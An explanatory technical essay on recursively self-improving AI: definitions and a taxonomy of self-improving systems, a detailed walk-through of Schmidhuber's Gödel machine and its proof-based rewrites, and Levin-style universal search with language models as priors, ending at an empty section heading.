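# Recursively self-improving AI: the mathematical specifications, the systems built so far, and the gap between them

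## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system changes itself in ways that also make it better at finding further changes. The simplest example would be a program that rewrites its own code, but the system can also be a whole laboratory where artificial intelligence (AI) helps build the next AI.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1965) gave the idea its best-known form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that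 people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) notes that many people have since questioned this. Good's argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be than the last, or how much work it will take to design. If each improvement is smaller than the one before, progress can level off rather than explode. Yudkowsky therefore restates the problem as one of returns, asking whether a system that keeps using its gains in ability to improve itself can go on making gains of a useful size.

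*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's argument as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers together. The argument therefore doesn't require a program that edits itself. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" means only that the process acts on itself, with no further philosophical implications.

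The term "recursive self-improvement" is used in different ways today. Scribner (2026), in the Axios news article *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, describes it as an AI model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, similarly connects "full" recursive self-improvement with systems that can build their own successors entirely. Both descriptions concern who does the work. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, focuses instead on what improves, and requires that the system get "better at getting better". Only this requirement explains the word "recursive", and a system can meet it with people still involved.

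### The parts of a self-improving system

Most recent systems of this kind are built on a *foundation model*, a large pretrained model that is usually a language model. Training adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers inside its neural network. By itself, the model takes an input, returns an output and keeps nothing between calls. The *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness, is the ordinary program around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the configuration at time *t* as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold, and divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An *agent* is a model and scaffold that together pursue a goal over many steps.

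The scaffold is easier to change than the weights. An edit to the scaffold takes minutes, and a programmer can undo it. Changing the weights requires training, which is slow and expensive but alters the model's behaviour on all kinds of tasks.

A description of how such a system improves itself must specify five things. The most obvious is what the system may change. A system might be allowed to rewrite its prompts but not its weights, or its weights but not the code that trains them.

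The *improver* is the part that proposes and writes the changes. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, give a compact definition. An improver is a program *I* that takes a measure of success *u*, an existing solution *s* and a language model *L*, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much greater than u(s).

Nothing in this formula prevents *s* from being the source code of *I*. In that case the improver is working on itself.

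The *acceptance rule* determines whether the system keeps a proposed change. It may require a mathematical proof, a higher test score or a person's approval. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in a broader concept of an improver, which proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Treating the rule separately is more useful because a system can easily rewrite the code that generates its proposals without changing the rule its designers set for accepting them.

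The *utility function* is the formal measure of success that the system tries to increase, written as *u* in the formula above. It differs from the acceptance rule. Suppose a programming agent's utility is the fraction of bugs it repairs, out of all the bugs it will ever encounter. Nobody can compute that number in advance, so the acceptance rule has to use a proxy, such as the agent's score on a hundred known bugs. A change to the agent can raise that score without changing the utility.

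The last element is *resources*: computing time, calls to the model, data, money and human labour. They must be counted separately because almost any system does better with more of them. Yampolskiy does not count such gains as recursive. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has runs better but does not get better at improving itself, whereas engineering a faster type of memory might count as recursive improvement.

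The usual stand-in for utility is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. With a benchmark, deciding whether to accept an edit takes little effort, but it is easy to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of some kind, and an improver tries 100 edits, none of which has any effect. If each edited version is scored on a fresh sample of 20 tasks, the best one will typically solve 15 or 16 by luck alone. On another 20 tasks, it will fall back to about 10.

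Researchers guard against this with a *held-out test*, a set of tasks that they keep out of the search and use only to measure the result. Zelikman and colleagues, for instance, tested their improved programs on 50 problem instances that they had not used during the improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of self-improving robots, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) insist that held-out results must not influence the updates being assessed, because a test that guides the search is no longer held out. Liu and colleagues note that the benchmark RSIBench-Data uses some of the same tasks to choose the best model version and to run the official evaluation, which limits what a high score can show about performance on new tasks.

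### Three cases, of which one is recursive

A language model that drafts a summary, criticises it and writes a better one has improved its answer but not itself. Its weights and scaffold are unchanged when the task ends, so its next summary will start with the same faults. Saving the improved summary does not change the system. Liu and colleagues draw the boundary by what the update changes, which here is a piece of text and not the system that wrote it.

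Han and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to grasp objects. Every night a training program goes through the day's failed grasps and adjusts the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into movements. The next day the robot grasps better, and it keeps the improvement. This system improves itself, but its improver, the training program, is fixed. On the hundredth night the program selects failures, scores them and computes adjustments just as it did on the first.

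In the third case, the same robot's software detects that its records contain too few examples of objects slipping. It rewrites the procedure that selects what to practise and trains with the new version from then on. The improver itself has changed, and it makes the next change to the robot in its modified form.

Han and colleagues put the difference into two equations. Let *x* be the learner (here the grasping policy), φ the procedures that improve it, including the acceptance rule, and *D* the experience collected in round *t*:

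x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), where the update U runs under φ(t)

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

The first line produces a better learner. The second uses a revision operation *R* to produce a new version of the improving procedures. With a fixed improver, the second line reduces to φ(t+1) = φ(t), and only the learner changes from one step to the next. Repeating this process may be very effective, but what the system learns never changes how it learns. The third case is recursive because the output of the second line feeds back into the first.

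A fixed improver also tends to stop finding improvements. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a program that optimises other programs for speed and then receives its own source code as input. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent (these figures are illustrative guesses), and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. Although the program operates on itself, it only becomes faster at applying the optimisations it already has, and without new ones it soon has no improvements left to make.

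The third case is hard to judge by inspection alone, partly because a changed improver may be no better than the old one, or worse. Han and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a system revised its improver and went on using the revision from the claim that the revision led to larger gains afterwards. The second claim needs its own evidence. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a suitable control, a version of the system that keeps its initial improver while everything else improves on the same budget. If the full system does no better than this control, revising the improver has contributed nothing.

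The other complication arises with agents whose task is programming. Such an agent's scaffold is itself a program, so an edit that makes the agent better at programming may also make it better at editing itself, even if nobody intended to change the improver. A component belongs to the learner or the improver depending on how it is used, as Han and colleagues say of robots, and the same component can belong to both.

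### Weak examples

Systems that can change all five of their parts are hard to find outside theory. The Gödel machine, a mathematical design from 2003, comes closest. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine can rewrite every component, including the one that searches for rewrites, if it first proves that the change is worthwhile. Systems that people have built can change some parts but not others. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) classes systems as precursors to recursive self-improvement, rather than complete instances of it, if they evolve under largely fixed rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes.

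A system can fairly be called a "weak example" if it feeds changes back into its own improvement while some of the five parts stay fixed. The feedback is real, but each fixed part limits how far it can go. If the weights never change, the quality of the proposals depends on what the model could already do. A fixed acceptance rule can miss whole classes of good changes, however much the other parts improve. A fixed budget caps the number of attempts. These limits aren't necessarily design flaws. A fixed utility function, in particular, makes it possible to compare one version of a system with the next.

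Some writers set a stricter standard. Yampolskiy calls self-improvement "weak" if the algorithm itself doesn't change, as with the robot and its fixed training program, and "strong" if the system improves its ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction and judges that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level by July 2026.

Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that improves other programs by calling the language model GPT-4, and then had it improve its own code. The subtitle of their paper describes this as "recursively self-improving code generation", but they are careful to state in the abstract that "this is not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model itself never changes. They also supplied the utility function and decided beforehand how many rounds the process would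 run. By the standard above, the Self-Taught Optimizer is a weak example of recursive self-improvement.

### What improves, and how far people are involved

Researchers use terms like "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" loosely, and each can refer to very different ambitions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what the system improves.

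| What the system improves | What this includes | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in deployment | Revising answers, adjusting weights while in use, editing the scaffold | 393 |
| Its weights, through a training phase | Training on data, rewards or tasks that the model generates | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Building better judges, verifiers and scoring rubrics | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

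The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The second axis is how much of the loop runs without people. With a *human in the loop*, a person reviews each change. With a *human on the loop*, an automatic signal such as a test result guides the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a *closed loop*, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review. Chen and colleagues classify nearly all the papers as human on the loop and find few closed loops in any category.

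That finding covers only a sample of published research. The search favoured recent and active topics (74 percent of the papers date from 2026), keyword rules did much of the sorting, and one person made the corrections. The most advanced loops are probably inside the leading AI companies, whose work is visible only where they choose to publish it.

Chen and colleagues also require more than a changing improver for full recursive self-improvement. They use the term *bounded self-refinement* when a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. *Open-ended* recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. A robot that rewrites its own practice schedule would not qualify as open-ended if an outside test still decides what counts as a successful grasp, even though its improver changes. The number of systems counted as recursive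 therefore depends on whether a changing improver is enough.

Neither axis measures whether the improver gets better, and autonomy is a poor guide to it. The nightly training program in the robot example could run unattended for years as a closed loop while its improver stayed fixed. But a laboratory whose staff approve every change could be improving recursively, if the changes they approve make the next ones easier to find. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise treats loop closure as one of three dimensions that need not rise together, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that AI doing a growing share of research work does not by itself demonstrate sustained recursive improvement.

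## How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it proves mathematically that the change raises its utility. The proof starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, software and surroundings. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber specified the design down to its individual instructions in *Gödel Machines* (2003), and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

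### The machine and its goal

The machine runs in discrete steps, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to a lifetime T that its designers may or may not know. Its complete condition at step t is a single string of bits, s(t). On an ordinary computer, this string would cover the contents of memory, the registers and the pointer to the next instruction. Everything outside the machine is the environment, whose condition is Env(t). At each step the hardware performs one elementary operation, according to a fixed function F:

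s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

Schmidhuber names certain parts of the string. The variable *time* holds the number of the current step, and *x* holds the latest input from the environment. No program on the machine can write directly to either. The variable *y* holds the output, which might be control signals for a robot. The variable *p* holds the program that the machine is running, and the machine uses three more variables, *proof*, *switchprog* and *switchbit*, to replace that program.

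The initial program, p(1), divides the machine's time between a problem solver, *e*, and a *proof searcher*. The problem solver gets a fixed share of the time and computes outputs from inputs. It can start with any method the designers already have, even a poor one. The proof searcher uses the remaining time to look for a rewrite of *p* together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The problem solver and the proof searcher are both parts of *p*, so a rewrite can change or delete either.

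A typical utility function for the machine is the reward it can still expect to collect:

u(s, Env) = Eμ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, which the machine receives as part of its input. μ is a probability distribution over the ways the environment might respond, and Eμ is the average under that distribution, given the present state of the machine and environment. If the designers don't know μ, they can specify a set of candidates, and a theorem can then cover every distribution in the set. The machine's lifetime includes the steps it spends searching for proofs and rewriting itself, so *u* already accounts for the time that self-improvement takes.

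Designers can fit different tasks into this form. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine has until time T to find a short closed route through all the points of a network, and receives one reward at the end, 1 divided by the length of the best route it found. In another, it must settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes), and a proof or disproof at time t earns a reward of 1/t. Designers could also replace the average with the worst case, since the machine needs only a formal definition of *u*.

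### The axioms, and how a program can describe itself

The program p(1) contains a list of axioms in a formal language, and the proof searcher derives all its theorems from them. Schmidhuber divides the axioms into six kinds.

| Kind of axiom | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each operation changes the state | The instruction pointer moves on by one unless the program jumps |
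| Reward | Costs of computing and of outputs, and the value of inputs | An input of 11 in a certain position adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | Which inputs can follow which outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty | Arithmetic, probability, statistics and the handling of strings | The standard axioms of probability |
| Initial state | The contents of the machine at the start, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 of s(1) are 010 |
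| Utility | The goal | The formula for *u* above |

The environment axioms can be very weak. They might specify only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. Combined with the uncertainty axioms, they let the machine prove statements about likelihoods even in an unpredictable world, for instance that a certain input will arrive within 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998.

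The initial-state axioms describe p(1), yet they are themselves part of p(1). This looks circular, because a program that held a full copy of itself would need a copy inside the copy, and another inside that, without end. Schmidhuber's answer is short: a program can include instructions that print the whole program. An English sentence shows how this is possible:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

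Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the whole line, although the quoted part is only about half of it. The same words appear once as an instruction and once as text to copy.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the general pattern for a program that can obtain its own text. The program consists of a body H and a stored description of that body, φ(H). When the program runs, H decodes φ(H) to recover its own text, then adds an unchanged copy of φ(H) to complete the text of the whole program. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computation, guarantees that such programs exist. After an edit to H, the program must generate a new description to match.

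A Gödel machine does not need a complete description of itself at the start. Many facts about its behaviour follow without one, and it can read most of its own memory while it runs.

### One rewrite from start to finish

The proof searcher tests *proof techniques*, which are small programs that output proofs, instead of writing proofs directly. It does this because a short program can sometimes generate a very long proof.

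Suppose the searcher reaches a technique about a slow sorting routine inside the problem solver. It empties the variable *proof*, clears a scratch area of memory and starts the technique. The technique repeatedly calls the instruction *get-axiom(n)*, which appends the n-th axiom to *proof*, until it has the hardware axioms for every operation the sorting routine uses. It then calls *apply-rule(k, m, n)*, which applies the k-th rule of inference to theorems m and n and appends the result. One rule is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "A implies B". If the rule doesn't fit the two theorems, the machine interrupts the technique.

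When the technique needs facts about the machine's present state, it can call *state2theorem(m, n)*, which reads bits m to n of the state and appends a dated record of them, for instance that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine accepts this record as a theorem without deriving it, because it has just read the bits. Proofs can therefore use inputs from the environment and the output of programs the machine has run. The instruction does not work on bits that would change during the reading, such as the instruction pointer. To free storage, the technique can delete a theorem with *delete-theorem(m)*.

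No other instruction changes *proof*. A technique may spend time proving irrelevant theorems, but it can only add steps that follow from the axioms and observations, so the machine never has to check a finished proof line by line.

Meanwhile the technique has written a faster sorting routine, with the code to install it, in the scratch area. The instruction *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies this code into *switchprog*. The technique then calls the last of the six instructions, *check()*, which tests whether the latest theorem in *proof* is a *target theorem*. A target theorem has this form:

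u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here t₁ is a step in the near future at which the switch would take place, and s(t₁) and Env(t₁) are the states of the machine and the environment at that step. The machine's state includes a bit, *switchbit*, which starts at 0. Setting it to 1 commits the machine to running *switchprog*. The sign ⊕ means "with this value put in", so s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) is the state at t₁ with the bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The left side is therefore the utility of running *switchprog*, and the right side is the utility of continuing with *p*, which would keep solving problems and searching for other rewrites.

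Schmidhuber suggests proving this in two parts. The first part proves a prediction about the machine's memory, such as that at t₁ *switchprog* will hold a particular string and *p* will still be the initial program, but leaves the value of *switchbit* open. The second proves that the inequality holds in any state that fits this prediction. The proof only has to establish which side is larger, so it doesn't need the actual value of either.

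The theorem refers to a future step, t₁, because checking and switching take time. If too little time remains before t₁, *check()* stops without switching. Otherwise it sets *switchbit* to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to *switchprog*. *switchprog* can then overwrite anything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as *time* and *x*. In the sorting example, it would replace one routine, reset *switchbit* and return control to the proof searcher. A more drastic *switchprog* could replace the proof searcher, the axioms and *check()* itself.

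Schmidhuber lists a wide range of possible rewrites, including changing how the machine splits its time between problem solving and proof search, adding derived theorems to the axioms as shortcuts, and running experiments to learn about the environment. A machine with a lifetime of 100 years might spend 10 years building faster hardware. A machine might also make itself "dumb", in his word, by deleting its proof searcher if the best it can do is repeat one rewarding action for the rest of its life.

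### What "globally optimal" means

A system that accepts every small gain can get stuck at a program that no small change improves, even though a quite different program would do much better. Schmidhuber's *Global Optimality Theorem* is meant to show that a Gödel machine avoids this fault. The theorem applies when *u* has a formal definition and the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. In that case, whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* because it has proved a target theorem, starting that *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one.

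In the proof, leaving *switchbit* at 0 means that the old program keeps running, along with its proof searcher. The right side of the target theorem therefore already accounts for every *switchprog* that the searcher might find later and the delay before it finds each one. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that a consistent system could not then prove it.

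The most important feature of a Gödel machine is that it compares a new program with the old program's whole future, including what the old program would have turned itself into, rather than with the old program's present performance, as an ordinary optimiser does.

The result is much narrower than the phrase "globally optimal" suggests because, as Schmidhuber himself says, the optimality is relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. Suppose one rewrite would earn 1,000 units of reward over the rest of the machine's life. A better one would earn 1,200 if it were in place today, but the searcher would take so long to find it that only 900 could still be collected. Switching to the first rewrite now is then globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, even though it is not the best program. A bad proof searcher makes waiting less valuable, which lowers the standard a rewrite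 has to meet.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will find a target theorem soon, or at all. The guarantee concerns expected reward, so a justified rewrite can still turn out badly. If the designers wrote down the wrong utility function, the machine will make changes that are optimal for the wrong goal.

The proof that justifies a rewrite also covers its effects on all the rewrites that follow. This is Schmidhuber's reply to the common worry that the proof covers only the first rewrite, after which a damaged successor could do anything. The left side of the target theorem extends over the rest of the machine's life, so if the new code would later rewrite itself destructively, the loss counts against the present change. For the same reason, he sees no need for a second system to improve the improver and a third to improve the second.

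The same argument applies to changes in the machine's goal. The machine evaluates any new utility function by its current one, under which the enormous rewards of a bogus replacement are worth nothing. It can change its goal only if the change serves the current goal.

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) also gives a relaxed target theorem with "≥" in place of ">". A machine using this version rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse, so the rewrite is no longer guaranteed to be an improvement.

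### Consistent axioms can still be false

The last step in the proof of the Global Optimality Theorem does not follow from consistency alone. Consistency only means that the axioms do not contradict one another, and false axioms can also be consistent. Zhang and colleagues repeat the step in their restatement of the Gödel machine, where they use consistency to infer "a true utility comparison" from a proof.

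In pure logic, a consistent theory can still prove false statements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Adding the false axiom "the original theory is inconsistent" to such a theory therefore produces a larger theory that is still consistent (Oxford University Press blog, 2016). A theory has the stronger property of *soundness* if everything it proves is true. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) examines ω-consistency, a condition Gödel used in 1931 that is stronger than consistency but much weaker than soundness.

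The more likely source of trouble for a Gödel machine is an ordinary mistake about its hardware. For example, one axiom might specify a single step for a memory operation that takes a hundred on the actual chip, without conflicting with any other axiom. The machine could then validly prove that a problem solver built on the operation would be faster, install it and become slower.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) state the condition more carefully in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They study a similar design, in which an agent departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. They conclude that the agent does at least as well as its default as long as the theorems of its formal theory "are actually true".

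Consistency would be enough to rule out a false target theorem in one narrow case, where the axioms describe the machine and its world correctly and completely, with a known finite lifetime and known probabilities. Each side of the target theorem is then a finite calculation. A system that can carry out every such calculation will prove the right answer, so it could prove a wrong one only by contradicting itself. Even in this case, no proof inside the machine can establish that the axioms describe the hardware and the world correctly.

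Observation can make a false axiom more dangerous. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain bit will be 1 at a given step, but *state2theorem* records a 0. The proof system now contains a contradiction, from which standard logic can derive any statement, including a target theorem for any *switchprog*. None of the six instructions withdraws an axiom because an observation has refuted it. The machine can replace its axioms through a rewrite, but it has to justify that rewrite from its current axioms.

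Schmidhuber's remedy is to describe the hardware probabilistically, which he considers perhaps the most realistic approach because physical hardware makes errors. If the description gives a prediction a probability of 0.99, observing that the prediction failed does not contradict it. This removes one source of inconsistency, but the 0.99 could still be wrong.

### Two rewrites worked through

How hard a target theorem is to prove depends on the task and the axioms. Schmidhuber describes a case where the proof should be easy. The initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), a general method designed by Marcus Hutter, which needs an extremely long set-up phase before it acts. The environment contains a lever that gives the maximum reward each time the machine presses it, so the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing the lever.

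An example with invented figures shows what the proof has to do. Suppose 1,000,000 steps remain, and the set-up will take 400,000 of them and earn nothing. Pressing the lever earns 1 unit per step, the most any step can earn. Installing a rewrite that stops the set-up and starts pressing the lever takes 50 steps, so switching earns 999,950 units.

The value of not switching is harder to determine, because the proof searcher might soon find another rewrite. The technique can put an upper bound on this value without predicting what the searcher would find. Suppose it can prove from the hardware axioms that finding, checking and installing any other rewrite would take at least 200 steps. The machine earns nothing during those steps, so continuing can earn at most 999,800 units, even if everything afterward goes perfectly. That is less than 999,950, so the target theorem follows.

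Schmidhuber's other example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Suppose the machine has a trillion steps left and would spend a tenth of them in this subroutine. Doubling its speed frees 50 billion steps. If the rewrite takes a million steps, that is a negligible fraction of the steps it frees. Schmidhuber expects that the machine could easily prove the change worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or of leaving the code alone.

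This proof has a gap that the lever proof lacks. Saving steps does not by itself earn reward, so the technique must also show that the machine would use the extra time well. It must then compare the result with everything the unmodified machine might achieve. Fallenstein and Soares raise a general objection to this comparison, which is that a Gödel machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. For all it can prove, the unmodified machine might find a contradiction in the theory, use it to "prove" a target theorem, and happen to install the best possible program. Because the machine cannot rule this out, they argue, it cannot prove that any given action is strictly better than continuing unmodified.

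The lever example seems to escape the objection, because the limit of 999,800 holds even if the unmodified machine later becomes perfect. The faster subroutine example has no such limit. The relaxed target theorem doesn't obviously help either, since a rewrite would still have to match whatever the old machine might find by chance. A change that any programmer would accept at once can therefore be harder to justify than abandoning a whole problem-solving method. Further difficulties, which stem from a result called Löb's theorem, arise when the successor relies on proofs of its own.

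### Improvements the machine must ignore

Schmidhuber derives the main limit of his design from Gödel's work. If a formal system is consistent, covers arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, some true statements cannot be proved in it. These may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful, and a Gödel machine has to ignore such a rewrite even with unlimited computing power. A realistic machine must also ignore rewrites that can be proved useful only with more time or memory than it has.

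Schmidhuber concedes that for some environments and utility functions, the machine will never prove a target theorem. It then never replaces its initial problem solver, and it wastes all the time it uses to search for proofs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls an acceptance rule *sound* if it accepts only real improvements and *complete* if it accepts every real improvement. The paper proves that, in the fully general case, no program that always reaches a verdict can be both. A Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but it gives up completeness.

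Critics have asked whether this leaves any rewrites worth accepting. Rice's theorem, a related result, rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs compute. Schmidhuber answers that the theorem concerns all possible programs on infinitely many inputs, whereas a Gödel machine handles a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He adds that much of computer science consists of theorems about particular programs, which nobody in the field considers trivial even though they are by Rice's definition.

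His more general reply is that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". Researchers who want to know whether they can improve a program have to search for the answer themselves, and a Gödel machine would do that search for them.

The comparison holds for people who accept only proofs from the same axioms. Mathematicians can adopt a new axiom because it seems right, while the machine may change its axioms only after proving from the old ones that the change is useful. Programmers rarely prove that a change is useful. They time the old and new routines on many inputs and keep the faster one. They are sometimes wrong, but they also make many improvements that nobody has proved to be improvements.

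A Gödel machine could also use such tests by running both routines, recording the timings with *state2theorem*, and trying to prove that the new routine has the higher expected utility given those results. Its axioms would have to specify how past timings relate to future ones. Programmers also assume such a relation when they trust a test, but they don't have to write it down in a formal language first.

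## Universal search and the cost of ideal problem solvers

A Gödel machine has to search for useful proof techniques. These techniques are programs, and the machine can't try them one after another because some would run forever and no general test can identify those beforehand. In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a solution now called *universal search*. It runs all programs side by side and gives each a fixed share of the computing time.

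### Sharing time among all programs

Universal search suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution P over programs, which sets each program's share of the time. A common choice gives a program of l bits the probability 2^(−l), so short programs get the most time. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

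1. Set a time limit T = 1.
2. Run every program q for up to P(q)·T steps, including the time it takes to check the result.
3. If no program has solved the problem, double T and go back to step 2.

Suppose a 10-bit program would solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. Its share is 1/1,024, so it first gets enough time when T reaches 1,048,576. The rounds up to and including that one take at most 2.1 million steps in total, about 2,000 times what the program needs by itself. In general, if program p needs t steps, the search takes at most about 4t/P(p) steps, even though nobody knew p or t beforehand.

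Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a paper that first appeared in 1984, combines a program's length and running time in one measure:

Kt(x) = the minimum of l(p) + log t(p), over all programs p that output x

Searching candidate solutions in order of increasing Kt is the fastest method for any problem of this kind, up to a constant factor. With logarithms to base 2, the search takes about 2^Kt(x) steps (*The program is still there*, 2026). Adding one bit to the program therefore lengthens the search as much as doubling the program's running time does.

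### The Gödel machine's version

The Gödel machine's first proof searcher applies this method to proof techniques. Schmidhuber calls this search *bias-optimal proof search*, where "bias" means the prior. In phase i, the searcher runs every proof technique w with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for up to 2^i·P(w) steps, then undoes the technique's changes to the scratch memory. The search goes on until a technique proves a target theorem, which states that switching to new code now is better than continuing. Because techniques can read inputs and memory that change over the machine's life, the same technique may produce different proofs at different times.

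Suppose w needs f(k) steps to produce a proof of difficulty k. It gets that many steps once 2^i reaches f(k)/P(w), so the whole search takes

O(f(k)/P(w)) steps,

where O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". P(w) does not depend on k, so Schmidhuber shortens the bound to O(f(k)). As the proofs get harder, the search time grows no faster than the running time of the best technique. By contrast, a searcher that goes through the proofs themselves in order of size needs time exponential in the length of the proof.

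### The constant in numbers

The shortened bound hides the factor 1/P(w). Take a language with 64 equally likely instructions and a useful proof technique that is 20 instructions long:

P(w) = 64^(−20) = 2^(−120), so 1/P(w) ≈ 1.3 × 10^36

If the technique itself runs for a million steps, the search takes on the order of 10^42 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 quadrillion years.

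A better prior can greatly reduce this factor. A program's probability is the product of its instructions' probabilities, so a small increase in each one compounds over all 20 instructions.

| Probability of each correct instruction | Factor 1/P(w) for 20 instructions |
|---|---|
| 1/64 | 1.3 × 10^36 |
| 1/8 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 1/4 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 1/2 | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| 9/10 | 8 |

Even the high probabilities in this table are plausible for some instructions, because the grammar of a programming language often leaves only one option. Schmidhuber's example is an opening bracket, which must follow "While" in many languages.

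However, the probabilities must add up to 1, so a prior that favours some programs makes others less likely. If the prior gives each of the 20 instructions a probability of 1/1,000, the factor rises to 10^60. Designers can limit this risk by reserving half the search time for the uniform prior. The search then takes at most about twice as long as it would with the better of the two priors.

### Language models as priors

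A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it also defines a prior over programs. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend the theory of universal search to such models, for tasks where a checker can verify the answer. They prove that the largest speed-up available from training data D, when the solution is h, satisfies

log speed-up = I(h : D),

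where I(h : D) is the information that the solution shares with the data. In the example above, the technique takes 120 bits to specify. If the training data supplied 80 of them, the factor would fall from 2^120 to 2^40, or about 10^12.

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, used a language model in this role. The model proposed programs to explain a set of labelled examples, and ordinary code ran each program and kept the one with the fewest errors on examples held back for validation. From 200 examples, the method often recovered the exact rule, for instance for recognising prime numbers or palindromes. Plain enumeration would be infeasible, since an alphabet of 128 characters gives about 10^21 strings of just ten characters.

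In one run on prime numbers, the model began with simple rules about digits and eventually arrived at the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm. Its training data very probably contained that algorithm, so the solution and the data shared much information. The result is good evidence that a language model can be a useful prior, but weaker evidence that it can help find programs unlike any that people have written.

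Researchers disagree about how closely language models approximate Ray Solomonoff's ideal prior, which weights every possible explanation of the data by the length of its program. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that training approximates this prior, because reducing a model's prediction error implicitly searches for short programs that generate the data. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this view. It stresses that a universal mixture of predictors never does much worse than any predictor it contains, whatever the data, and that a predictor that ignores description length lacks this guarantee.

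However this dispute is resolved, a model can speed up a search if it assigns higher probability to useful programs. But universal search also guarantees that every program eventually gets enough running time, and sampling from a language model gives no comparable guarantee for programs to which the model assigns very low probability.

A good prior also doesn't reduce the computation each test requires. This matters for coding agents that use a language model to propose changes to programs. *BRAPO* (2026) points out that when the program being improved trains a model, every test is a training run, and the search can generate far more candidates than it can test.

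### Hutter's ideal agent and its computable version

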